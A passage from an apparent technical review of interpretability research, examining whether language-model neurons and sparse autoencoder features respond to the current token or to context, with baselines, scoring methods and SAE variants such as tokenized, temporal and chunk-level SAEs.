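$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[a \mid \text{token}])}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}}$$

The highest score a predictor can get using only the current token is the square root of the token share. This maximum is 1 for a pure token detector and 0.58 for neuron C, which fires on "leash" only in pet texts. It is 0.74 for the invented neuron that reads the pet component of its input, although 45% of that neuron's variance comes from the context and its interaction with the token. A predictor can therefore come close to the 0.8 mark using token identity alone, even when the neuron depends heavily on context.

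A description that scores higher than the table must contain some information about context. If the two score the same, the description does no better than a list of tokens, so its score is no evidence that the neuron responds to the meaning of the text. The tokens may still have related meanings. If "dog", "puppy" and "hound" all have high entries, "words for dogs" could be a good summary of the table. To check this, one could leave "hound" out of the table and test whether the description predicts the neuron's response to it.

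A neuron may depend on context even if a written description of it scores no better than a table with one entry per token. If both score 0.15, both miss nearly all of the neuron's behavior. Comparing neurons with token baselines is more useful for finding neurons that a table cannot explain. Bills and colleagues credit this method with the discovery of several, including neurons for similes. A table with one entry for "like" would poorly predict a neuron that fires on the word in "ran like the wind" but not in "I like tea".

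*Neuron to Graph* reports how a token table performs in each layer of a six-layer model, and compares it with a *neuron graph*, which also records the earlier tokens that the neuron needs. The study took the 20 texts that activate each neuron most strongly, split them in half, built the table from one half and tested it on the other. To build a graph, the method shortens each text to the smallest piece that keeps at least half the activation, masks the remaining tokens one by one to find the important ones, and tries likely substitutes for them.

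Precision here is the share of predicted firings that occur, and recall is the share of actual firings that the method predicts. F1 combines the two into one number, which is low if either is low.

| Layer | Table: precision | Table: recall | Table: F1 | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
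| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

Even in the last layer, about four in five firings were on tokens that had already made the neuron fire in the other half of the texts. But only about one in five of the table's predicted firings occurred, because the same tokens often appeared in contexts where the neuron did not fire. The token is therefore often necessary but not sufficient for the neuron to fire. A common token such as "the" could produce the same pattern, since it appears in nearly every text.

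This table stores each token's maximum activation, not its average, so a single strong response to a token is enough to predict that the neuron will fire wherever that token appears. That raises recall and lowers precision. The model's activation function makes it harder for many neurons to fire at once, so the results may look better than they would in an ordinary model.

### What the strongest examples leave out

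A neuron's strongest activations tend to occur where the token and the context both raise its input. The top examples for the invented pet neuron would therefore probably all show "dog" in texts about pets. GPT-4 could reasonably describe the neuron as responding either to the word "dog" or to discussions of pets, because neither the token nor the topic varies in the examples. GPT-4 is not given the weaker responses that would show the two effects separately.

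The choice of texts can also change what a neuron seems to represent. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 "neurons" in BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

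Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that activated a neuron most, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions (82%), so finding a pattern for a neuron does not show that the neuron is a special unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether any patterns hold across collections by checking whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27% of the neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one set of Wikipedia passages. Only 5.9% changed in the same direction in both, compared with about 3% expected by chance, so some patterns carry over but most don't.

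These "neurons" were entries in the final vector at a special marker that BERT places before each sentence, not MLP neurons. The current token was always the same, so every difference in their values came from the rest of the sentence. The study shows that relying on one collection can suggest the wrong context. With an MLP neuron, it can also make a token detector seem to respond to a topic, as may have happened with the "bases" neuron that an annotator linked to military text.

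### Testing descriptions on new texts

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand.

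The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of their firings were on such words. The F1 score was 0.56, far better than the zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, but even the best-scoring 0.6% of descriptions were unreliable. A description's original score was almost unrelated to its F1 score (a correlation of −0.1), although this comparison covers only original scores between 0.8 and 1.

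One of the errors shows how a description can leave out the effect of context. GPT-4 had described a neuron as responding to "most" and to words related to comparison. The neuron fired on "most" in a sentence about "most people", but not in one about "the most talented artist". The token was the same, so the context must have made the difference, but a single pair of sentences isn't enough to tell whether the cause was the word's sense or simply the word before it.

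Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. GPT-2's activation function gives a positive output for any positive input, however small, so a barely active neuron counted the same as a strongly active one. This probably makes the 50% figure look worse than a higher threshold would, but it makes the 64% figure look better.

The original score can be high despite these errors because it came from only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "dog", but its description is "dogs and leashes". If "leash" makes up 0.001% of all tokens, five random texts of 64 tokens have about a 0.3% chance of containing it, so the test would almost never catch the mistake. Huang and colleagues make the same argument with a neuron that fires on "2000" and a description that also includes "2001". Writing test sentences that contain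 the missing word fixes the problem.

### Testing whether the model uses the neuron

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons described as representing a concept affect how the model uses that concept. One of their examples uses the prompts "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

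They ran these tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 27% of the descriptions. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched it, then copied activations from different percentages of the ranked neurons. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as copying activations from randomly chosen neurons. Only the neurons described as responding to numbers did better than randomly chosen ones.

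Neurons chosen because they fired on the right tokens did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which one neuron was enough. The comparison favours this method, though, because it chose neurons using the test inputs. A single neuron can have a large effect by itself, as the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large did, but that neuron acts directly on the next word.

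Bills and colleagues had proposed an effect-based score of their own. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

$$1 - \frac{E\big[D(\text{output with predicted activations},\ \text{original output})\big]}{E\big[D(\text{output with average activation},\ \text{original output})\big]}$$

Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 1 if the predictions preserve the output exactly, and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average activation. They mostly used correlation instead because it takes much less computation. A high effect-based score would show that the description predicts the activations that matter for the output, but a lookup table could also score highly, so the score can't show whether the neuron responds to the token or the context.

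### "Words related to dogs"

More than 30% of the neuron descriptions from GPT-4 contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues give the example "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. With "words related to dogs", it is similarly unclear whether "saddle" or "cat" should activate the neuron.

It also leaves out the role of context. The phrase could describe a neuron that fires on "leash" in any text, one that fires on "leash" only in texts about dogs, or one that fires on every word in such texts. The tests for a missing headword, such as putting "leash" into an auditor's list, would distinguish these three cases.

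Some newer labels name both the token and its context. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* labels one neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B as firing on "is" before a definition or description. Since the definition comes after "is", the neuron can respond only to earlier signs of it. The paper also labels positive and negative activations separately, which avoids mixing the two in a single label or leaving one out. For another neuron in that layer, the positive label mentions "applications" and the negative one mentions conjunctions such as "but".

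### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses GPT-4o to write broad descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then to split them into simple statements such as "fires on the word 'Calculate'". Another program groups statements with similar wording and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining statement in up to five rounds, producing eight versions per round, and a separate model scores each version by how well it predicts the neuron's activations.

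They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best of up to 40 versions, if the final scores use the same texts as the selection. The scores are much higher than the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, but they are not comparable because Liu and colleagues used different models, a different simulator and only the most active neurons, and aimed each description at one part of a neuron's behaviour. They compared their method numerically only with the same method without rewriting,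 and used examples to compare it with an earlier method.

The number of descriptions isn't a reliable count of concepts, because the method groups sentences about the neuron instead of grouping the neuron's activations. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama got six final descriptions. One is about the "#" that starts a comment in Python code, and another is about the first character of a line that begins a comment, which is often the same "#". According to an early description, the neuron fires on "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the final six is about calculation. Another of the six is about oddly placed double curly brackets. The method uses these brackets to mark activating tokens for GPT-4o, so this description may well be about the marks and not the original text.

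Descriptions can easily mix tokens with wider categories, as they do for another neuron in layer 5. The earlier method described it as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Rolla, Corvallis and Stillwater, often near a mention of a university or state. *NeuronScope* produced three descriptions: the token "Rolla" in any text, towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world regardless of context. These are more like guesses about how widely the neuron responds than separate concepts. Testing the neuron on "Rolla" in a text about an unrelated subject, "Paris" in a travel guide, and "the" in an article about a college town would quickly rule out some of them.

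### Contrasting texts and effects on the output

Another way to improve a description is to look for cases where it fails. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and then revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. If a supposed "dog" neuron activates on "leash", useful counterexamples could include a text that uses "leash" but isn't about dogs, or a text about dogs that uses a different word.

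The *eleuther_fuzz* score on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring neurons and SAE features, tests whether a description distinguishes activating tokens from others. A language model reads the description and a text with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether those tokens should activate the feature. The activating texts include weak as well as strong responses, which avoids some of the bias of using only top examples. In the other texts, random tokens are highlighted. But if those texts are about unrelated subjects, the model can often answer correctly from the topic without checking which tokens are highlighted. Highlighting the wrong token in an activating text would better test whether the description identifies the right one.

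EleutherAI, a research group, tried asking the explaining model to list the activating tokens and the important context tokens separately before writing a description. One of its examples contains the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". All three are idioms, but a table of their last words would contain only "moon", "home" and "eye".

Other methods give the explaining model information about a neuron's output. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a version of OpenAI's method modified in May 2025, provides the tokens whose scores the neuron raises most. This could help identify a neuron that fires on "old" because "dog" is likely to follow. But a description that mixes inputs with outputs may wrongly predict that the neuron fires on "dog" itself. The modified version also includes an instruction to leave out phrases such as "related to". This shortens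 the labels, but "dogs" is no clearer than "words related to dogs" about what activates the neuron.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) also scores some descriptions by the effect of changing a feature's activation. With this *intervention scoring*, the paper explains SAE features that earlier scoring methods did not, which is consistent with some features being easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them.

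*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes models to describe internal features directly and to report which parts of an input or of the model affect an answer. It finds evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining its own computations, and uses this advantage to train explainers with less data. But the feature descriptions used for training come from an automated procedure like the ones above. If that procedure labels a "leash" detector "words related to dogs", the new explainer learns to give the same vague answer.

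## Whether sparse autoencoders separate tokens from contexts

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would solve the problem of polysemantic neurons by finding features that each respond to only one thing and so need only one short description. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and found features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Many were *token-in-context features*, such as one that fires on "the" in mathematical text.

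A *monosemantic* feature responds to one thing, which may be a token, a topic or a token within a topic. A feature that fires on every "leash" and nowhere else is as monosemantic as one that fires on text about keeping pets. We can therefore ask how much SAE features, like neurons, depend on the current token and how much on the text before it.

### Why single positions favour tokens

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct the vector at one position. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that this pushes the features towards representing tokens, partly because the vector at a position still resembles the one its token produces alone. They ran several models on single tokens, preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and compared the residual vectors with those at the end of 38,000 longer prompts. The cosine similarities were high in every model and layer.

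In more than 20% of prompts, the closest single-token vector belonged to the prompt's own last token, or to a variant that differed only in capitals or spacing. This held even for Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens makes a chance match very unlikely. These matches are better evidence than high similarities, which would prove little alone because all of a model's residual vectors may share a large common component. The result also fits Houghton and colleagues' finding that a good part of the variation in hidden states comes from the word itself.

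But context had the larger share in that study, so the resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Dooms and Wilhelm also point to frequency. In web text, some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. A feature for "the" reduces the reconstruction error at every "the", while a feature for a rare combination of distant clues helps only occasionally. Consistent with this, the SAEs they examined reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features.

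Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a further reason, which would apply even if the SAE had a perfect set of directions. Suppose a vector has one component of size $a$ along a fixed direction, such as that of the word "wait", and a second part of typical size $b$ spread at random over $m$ other directions, such as the many ways of phrasing an argument. If all the directions are perpendicular, the coefficients that minimise the SAE's loss are

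$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector's component along direction $i$. The sparsity penalty shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that were smaller than that to begin with.

With $a = b = 1$, $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the "wait" component shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other 100 components have a typical size of 0.1, half the threshold of 0.2, so most of them become zero, and together they keep about 1% of their squared length. The sparse code therefore contains almost nothing except the word, although the two parts were equally large in the original vector. Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of how SAEs train. A real SAE learns its directions, and could learn one for any phrasing that is common enough.

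### A lookup table for tokens

In a web summary of *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm write that the project began when they browsed Neuronpedia, where the vast majority of features seemed to them to depend on tokens. To check this, they examined a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found that 76% of its features responded to at least one token presented alone.

Context may still matter to some of the 76% of features, because a token-in-context feature may respond weakly to its bare token and strongly to the same token in the right text. When Dooms and Wilhelm used the bare tokens to predict what activates each of these features, their top prediction was right for 39% of them, and at least one prediction was right for 66%. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in this family of SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

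Their remedy is to give the SAE another way to represent the token. A *tokenized SAE* adds a learned vector $\ell(t)$ for the current token $t$ to the reconstruction:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + \ell(t)$$

Apart from the last term, this is an ordinary SAE, and the features' activations $z$ still depend only on $h$. If the SAE had no features, the table with the lowest squared error would store each token's average vector, which accounts for the between-token variance in the split used earlier. The features would then have to account only for how each occurrence differs from its token's average. In practice, the table and the features train together, and each token's entry in the table starts as half the vector that the token produces alone.

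In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final accuracy 6 to 10 times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested both kinds on Pythia-1.4B by replacing the model's vectors with the SAEs' reconstructions. At layer 12, the replacement raised the prediction loss by 7.6% with an ordinary SAE and 4.5% with a tokenized one. At layer 20, the figures were 15.5% and 12.1%. The Pythia SAEs were trained only briefly, so the gap might change with more training.

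Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized GPT-2 SAEs responded to a single token. This count includes only strong activations, so it probably exaggerates the drop from 76%. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of several SAEs by hand, without knowing which SAE each feature came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Adding the table to one common SAE design raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0, though they acknowledge that the sample is small.

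Few of the remaining features are about topics. Of the first 25 in one tokenized SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm assigned only one to an overall theme, the storylines of films. Many of the others respond to short sequences, such as "shown that" and "found that", or a number followed by "feet" or "meters". These features are context-selective, but the context they depend on may be only one or two tokens long, so removing the single tokens seems to have freed features mainly for short phrases.

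### How many features depend on tokens

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) searches 3.5 million features from five models for those that fire on only one vocabulary item and its variants. These features are the SAE equivalent of token detectors. Like GPT-2's unigram neurons, they are concentrated at the start of the network, in layer 0. This concentration is compatible with the high figure for layer 8 of GPT-2, because a feature that responds to ten different tokens, or to one token mostly in certain texts, can still respond to a bare token.

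The number of single-token features also depends heavily on the SAE. In layer 0, they were about 46 times as common in GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma models, as in LlamaScope, a similar collection for Llama. GemmaScope uses an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, while LlamaScope uses TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. The two collections were also trained on different models, so the activation function may not explain the whole gap. A count of single-token features from one collection therefore can't be generalized to all language models.

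Even features with abstract labels can depend on specific tokens. Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues repeated this procedure in 14 main experiments with different models, layers and datasets, and in each they kept the 100 features with the largest difference. Depending on the experiment, 30% to 78% of these features had more than half of their total activation on their 30 strongest tokens.

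Like token entropy, this figure averages over contexts, so it can't show whether a feature fires on every "wait" or only in some texts. Ma and colleagues therefore inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary web text. They tried single tokens, short sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them, and classified the feature by the strongest effect.

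The insertions raised activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations in 45% to 90% of the features, and by at least 0.8 in 23% to 66%. The average increase ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations, about as large as the original difference between reasoning text and ordinary text, which averaged 0.68 to 1.04. A few inserted words could therefore produce much of the difference that had made these look like reasoning features. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where activation rose by 0.8 or more in only 1% or 2% of features. Some insertions included several words, so a "token-driven" feature in this study may need a short phrase rather than a single token.

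Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the features that hardly responded to the insertions. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature detects, wrote texts that should activate it despite containing no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to try to stop the feature from firing. None of the features passed. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed. These features depend on context, but they respond to a style of writing rather than to reasoning.

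The test is strict because a language model searched for exceptions to each feature in up to ten rounds. Few neurons with a one-word label would pass it either. Ma and colleagues also note that a model could represent reasoning with many features together, which testing one feature at a time would miss.

Ait Hou and Hwa also applied their Sense Selectivity Index, which compares activations on two senses of a word, to SAE features. In GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the active features in a layer were sense-blind, with an index below 0.5. In Pythia-410M the range was 19% to 36%. An SAE with 128,000 features had nearly the same share of sense-blind features as one with 32,000.

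A low index is even weaker evidence about SAE features than about neurons, because SAE features are usually zero. Suppose a feature fires in one of ten sentences with the financial sense of "bank" and in none of ten with the riverside sense. Its index is 0.45, so it would count as sense-blind, although it may have nothing to do with the word "bank". The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many features were active in only one or two sentences.

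Ait Hou and Hwa describe one sense-blind feature in detail, number 5132 in a layer-8 SAE for GPT-2. It responds about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Neuronpedia's automatic label for it, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is badly wrong, because the feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. However, a detector for the form "church" should not fire on "kick". This feature fires on both, and on nearly half of all other inputs, so it distinguishes words no better than it distinguishes senses and isn't a good example of a word-form feature.

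### Features that separate word senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the rest. The test checks whether the SAE feature most active at the word is the same in both sentences. Ideally, "space" has the same top feature in sentences about a gap between teeth and a clearing in the jungle, but a different one in a sentence about astronauts.

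Both halves of the test are necessary, because an SAE with random activations would nearly always have different top features for the two sentences and would therefore seem to separate senses almost perfectly. A similar problem affects another of the study's results, that sentences with different meanings are further apart in SAE features than in the model's own activations. Sparse vectors with few active entries in common are far apart whatever the sentences mean, so the distance is informative only if sentences with the same meaning remain close.

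In GPT-2 Small, accuracy improved as the SAE grew, but levelled off at about 64 features for each dimension of the model's vector, or roughly 49,000 features. This could explain why Ait Hou and Hwa saw little difference between 32,000 and 128,000 features, since most of the gain would come at smaller sizes. From about the sixth layer on, different meanings of a word more often had different top features. SAEs trained on attention output separated the meanings more often than those trained on MLP output, which might be expected because attention brings in the context. But they did worse on a score that also requires the same feature for the same meaning.

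The activation function also mattered. TopK and JumpReLU did worse on PS-Eval than plain ReLU, although they became popular because they give more accurate reconstructions for a given number of active features. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee better separation of senses. Minegishi and colleagues trained most of these SAEs on sentences from the same dataset as the test, so the ranking may differ for SAEs trained on general text.

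The researchers examined what the top features represent by looking at which next tokens each one promotes. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, these include "flight", "gravity" and "craft". For "space" as the gap between teeth, they include "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The results for "ball" are less convincing. In the sports sentence, the top feature promotes "handler" and "player". In the sentence about a formal dance, it promotes "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". This second feature seems to represent the first letters of a longer word rather than a dance. PS-Eval still counts the pair as a success because the two features differ, but that difference doesn't prove that each feature represents its sense of the word.

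He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, took a different approach and trained an SAE on weights instead of activations. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector $h$ with a fixed row of weights $w_v$, one row for each token $v$. The SAE expresses each row as an average row $\mu$, plus a few features with directions $d_i$, plus a remainder $r_v$. The score then becomes

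$$h \cdot w_v = h \cdot \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(h \cdot d_i) + h \cdot r_v$$

Each feature's contribution to a token's score is the product of a number that depends only on the token, $z_{v,i}$, and one that depends only on the text so far, $h \cdot d_i$. The token "bug" always has the same coefficients $z_{v,i}$, but insect features contribute more to its score in a text about insects, and software features contribute more in a text about programming.

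He and colleagues tested this on the ambiguous nouns of CoarseWSD-20. For each sense, they used training sentences to choose the eight features whose contributions differed most from those for the other senses. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with every sense weighted equally.

| Model | Words | Eight features per sense | Same method, shuffled sense labels | Full vector |
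|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20 | 89.9 | 40.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 92.3 | 40.7 | 97.1 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 13 | 79.8 | 42.2 | 92.0 |

A few features are thus enough to identify the sense most of the time, although the full vector does better in all three models. But the features were not learned from activations, so the result doesn't show that ordinary SAE features separate senses equally well. The result also concerns the sense of a word the model is scoring as a possible next word. In the study's main example, the prompt ends just before "bug", at *The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a*.

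An SAE can have both sense-blind features and features that separate senses. It describes each vector as a sum of several features, so it could represent "bank" near "loan" as a feature for the token "bank" plus one for finance, and "bank" near "river" as the same token feature plus one for landscape. The combination identifies the sense even though the token feature is sense-blind, and this may be a good description of what the model computes. A sense-blind feature is a problem mainly when it is labeled as representing a meaning.

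### Feature absorption and the silent headword

A feature for pets might fire on "leash" and "kennel" but not on "dog". One possible cause is feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Ma and colleagues cite an example from Chanin and colleagues (2025), in which a feature for words that start with "s" does not fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead.

The same could happen with "dog". Suppose the vector at "dog" is $p + d$, where $p$ is the pet direction and $d$ is specific to "dog", and the vector at "leash" is $p + l$. Let $p$, $d$ and $l$ be perpendicular and have length one. An SAE can rebuild "dog" exactly in two ways:

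| Features available | Pet feature on "dog" | "Dog" feature on "dog" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $d$ | 1 | 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| $p$ and $(p + d)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

The solution in the lower row has a lower sparsity penalty because the "dog" feature now includes the pet direction, so the pet feature no longer needs to fire. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the pet feature's encoder weights are $p - d$, its activation on "dog" is $(p - d) \cdot (p + d) = 0$, while on "leash" it is $(p - d) \cdot (p + l) = 1$. This advantage depends on "dog" nearly always coming with the pet component. In "hot dog" the pet component may be absent, and the "dog" feature would then wrongly add it.

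Absorption should affect common words most. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the most frequent tokens tend to have their own features, while rarer ones share features with tokens of similar meaning. A headword is often the most common word in its group, so a feature for pets could fire on "kennel" but not on "dog", because "dog" is frequent enough to have its own feature and "kennel" isn't.

In this example, the pet feature does not fire on "dog" because of the SAE, not the model. The vectors at "dog" and "leash" both have a pet component of 1, so any later layer that reads this direction gets the same input from both. Measuring $p \cdot h$ directly would show this. Another sign is the cosine similarity of 0.71 between the "dog" and pet features, which arises because the "dog" feature contains the pet direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* works with neurons instead,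 which avoids absorption by an SAE but brings back the problem of polysemantic units.

A lookup table for tokens would probably not help. The table can store the average vector for "dog" and the average vector for "leash", both of which include the pet component. The pet feature would then probably fire on either word only where the surrounding text adds to that component.

### Training on neighbouring tokens

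Ordinary SAE training treats the positions in a text as unrelated. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use the fact that they aren't. The topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the word and its part of speech change. They therefore set aside 20% of an SAE's features as "high-level" and trained those to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens. The loss for each position is

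$$\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t^{\text{high}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t^{\text{all}} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{contrast}}$$

The high-level features must rebuild the vector as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% then fill in what is missing. Half of the contrast term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{i}, z_{t-1}^{i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{i}, z_{t-1}^{j})}$$

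and the other half is the same with the two positions exchanged. Here $z_t^i$ is the list of high-level activations at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The term is small when neighbouring tokens of one text have similar activations and tokens from different texts don't. Without the comparison between texts, features could satisfy it by never changing.

Bhalla and colleagues compared these SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which have the same nested split but no contrast term. In Gemma-2-2B, they measured the largest jump in each feature's activation between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's vector. This averaged 0.10 for the high-level features, compared with 0.15 for the same group in the Matryoshka SAE. It averaged 0.15 for the remaining features, compared with 0.12 in the Matryoshka SAE, and the average for all features hardly differed between the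 two. The training seems to have separated smooth features from jumpy ones more than it made the SAE smoother overall.

The sorting is still useful. Simple classifiers using only a few features identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, more accurately than with the other SAEs. Adding high-level features to the model's activations also steered its writing towards a topic with less damage to coherence than adding features from other SAEs, which often made the model repeat particular words when added strongly.

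The new SAEs reconstructed the models' activations almost as well as the alternatives did. They explained 75% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 94% in Pythia-160M, at most one percentage point less than the alternatives. To encourage longer-range features, Bhalla and colleagues also tried comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. In Pythia-160M, this raised accuracy at identifying the question by 11 percentage points but lowered accuracy at identifying a word's part of speech by 10.

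Some features also fire for too long. When Bhalla and colleagues joined several unrelated texts, certain features kept firing into the next text. They suggest that the model itself retains earlier context. The training could also contribute, because it rewards features for persisting from one token to the next.

Under this objective, a high-level pet feature should fire on "leash", and even on "the", throughout a text about pets, whether or not "dog" appears. The contrast term might also discourage absorption, because a feature that turns off at "dog" and back on at the next word makes neighbouring activations less similar. But the training partly produces this smoothness, so a smooth pet feature is weak evidence that any single neuron in the model behaves the same way.

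### Training on whole passages

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs that encode the average of the model's vectors over a *chunk* of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens, rather than the vector at each position. Averaging weakens the influence of each token. If every vector were a constant topic part plus an independent token part, averaging 64 of them would leave the topic part unchanged and divide the typical size of the token part by eight.

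They trained three versions. *Mean-Chunk* reconstructs the average it receives. *Cross-Chunk* uses the average of one chunk to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately. Details of wording in one chunk seldom help to predict the next, so training pushes this version more towards keeping the topic. *Joint-Chunk* does both.

The SAEs, including the token-level ones used for comparison, were all for Qwen3.5-9B and had 65,536 features. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and had a judge look at ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features qualified, though that was about twice the 17.2% in an ordinary SAE.

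Wang and colleagues also tested for the problem that Ma and colleagues had raised. They looked for features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another, and then removed verbal cues such as "wait" from the test passages. The chosen Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of these passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. A Temporal SAE detected reasoning best on the original passages, which suggests that its features relied on the verbal cues. Wang and colleagues did not search for exceptions to each feature as aggressively as Ma and colleagues did, so the Mean-Chunk features might also fail the stricter test.

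Cross-Chunk was better than the Temporal SAE at finding related passages. Given one chunk, it ranked the neighbouring chunk from the same document among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, although the two chunks shared few words. Related vocabulary could be enough to produce these matches. A passage with "leash" and "kennel" could match one with "dog" and "puppy" because all four words raise the same pet component, much as topic words add up in the first-layer neurons Gibson studied.

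Mean-Chunk can still use features to represent any wording that survives the averaging, while Cross-Chunk is not rewarded in training for keeping information specific to one passage. Wang and colleagues report that Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk almost as accurately as a dense network trained on the same task, but this accuracy does not measure how much of its own input Cross-Chunk preserves.

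Both also lose the position of each activation. If a pet feature is active for a chunk of 64 tokens that contains "dog", "leash" and "the", its single activation can't show which of them contributed, or whether the feature would have been inactive on "dog". Comparing chunks with and without the word would show its effect on the average, but measuring the feature's response at "dog" itself requires an activation recorded at that token.
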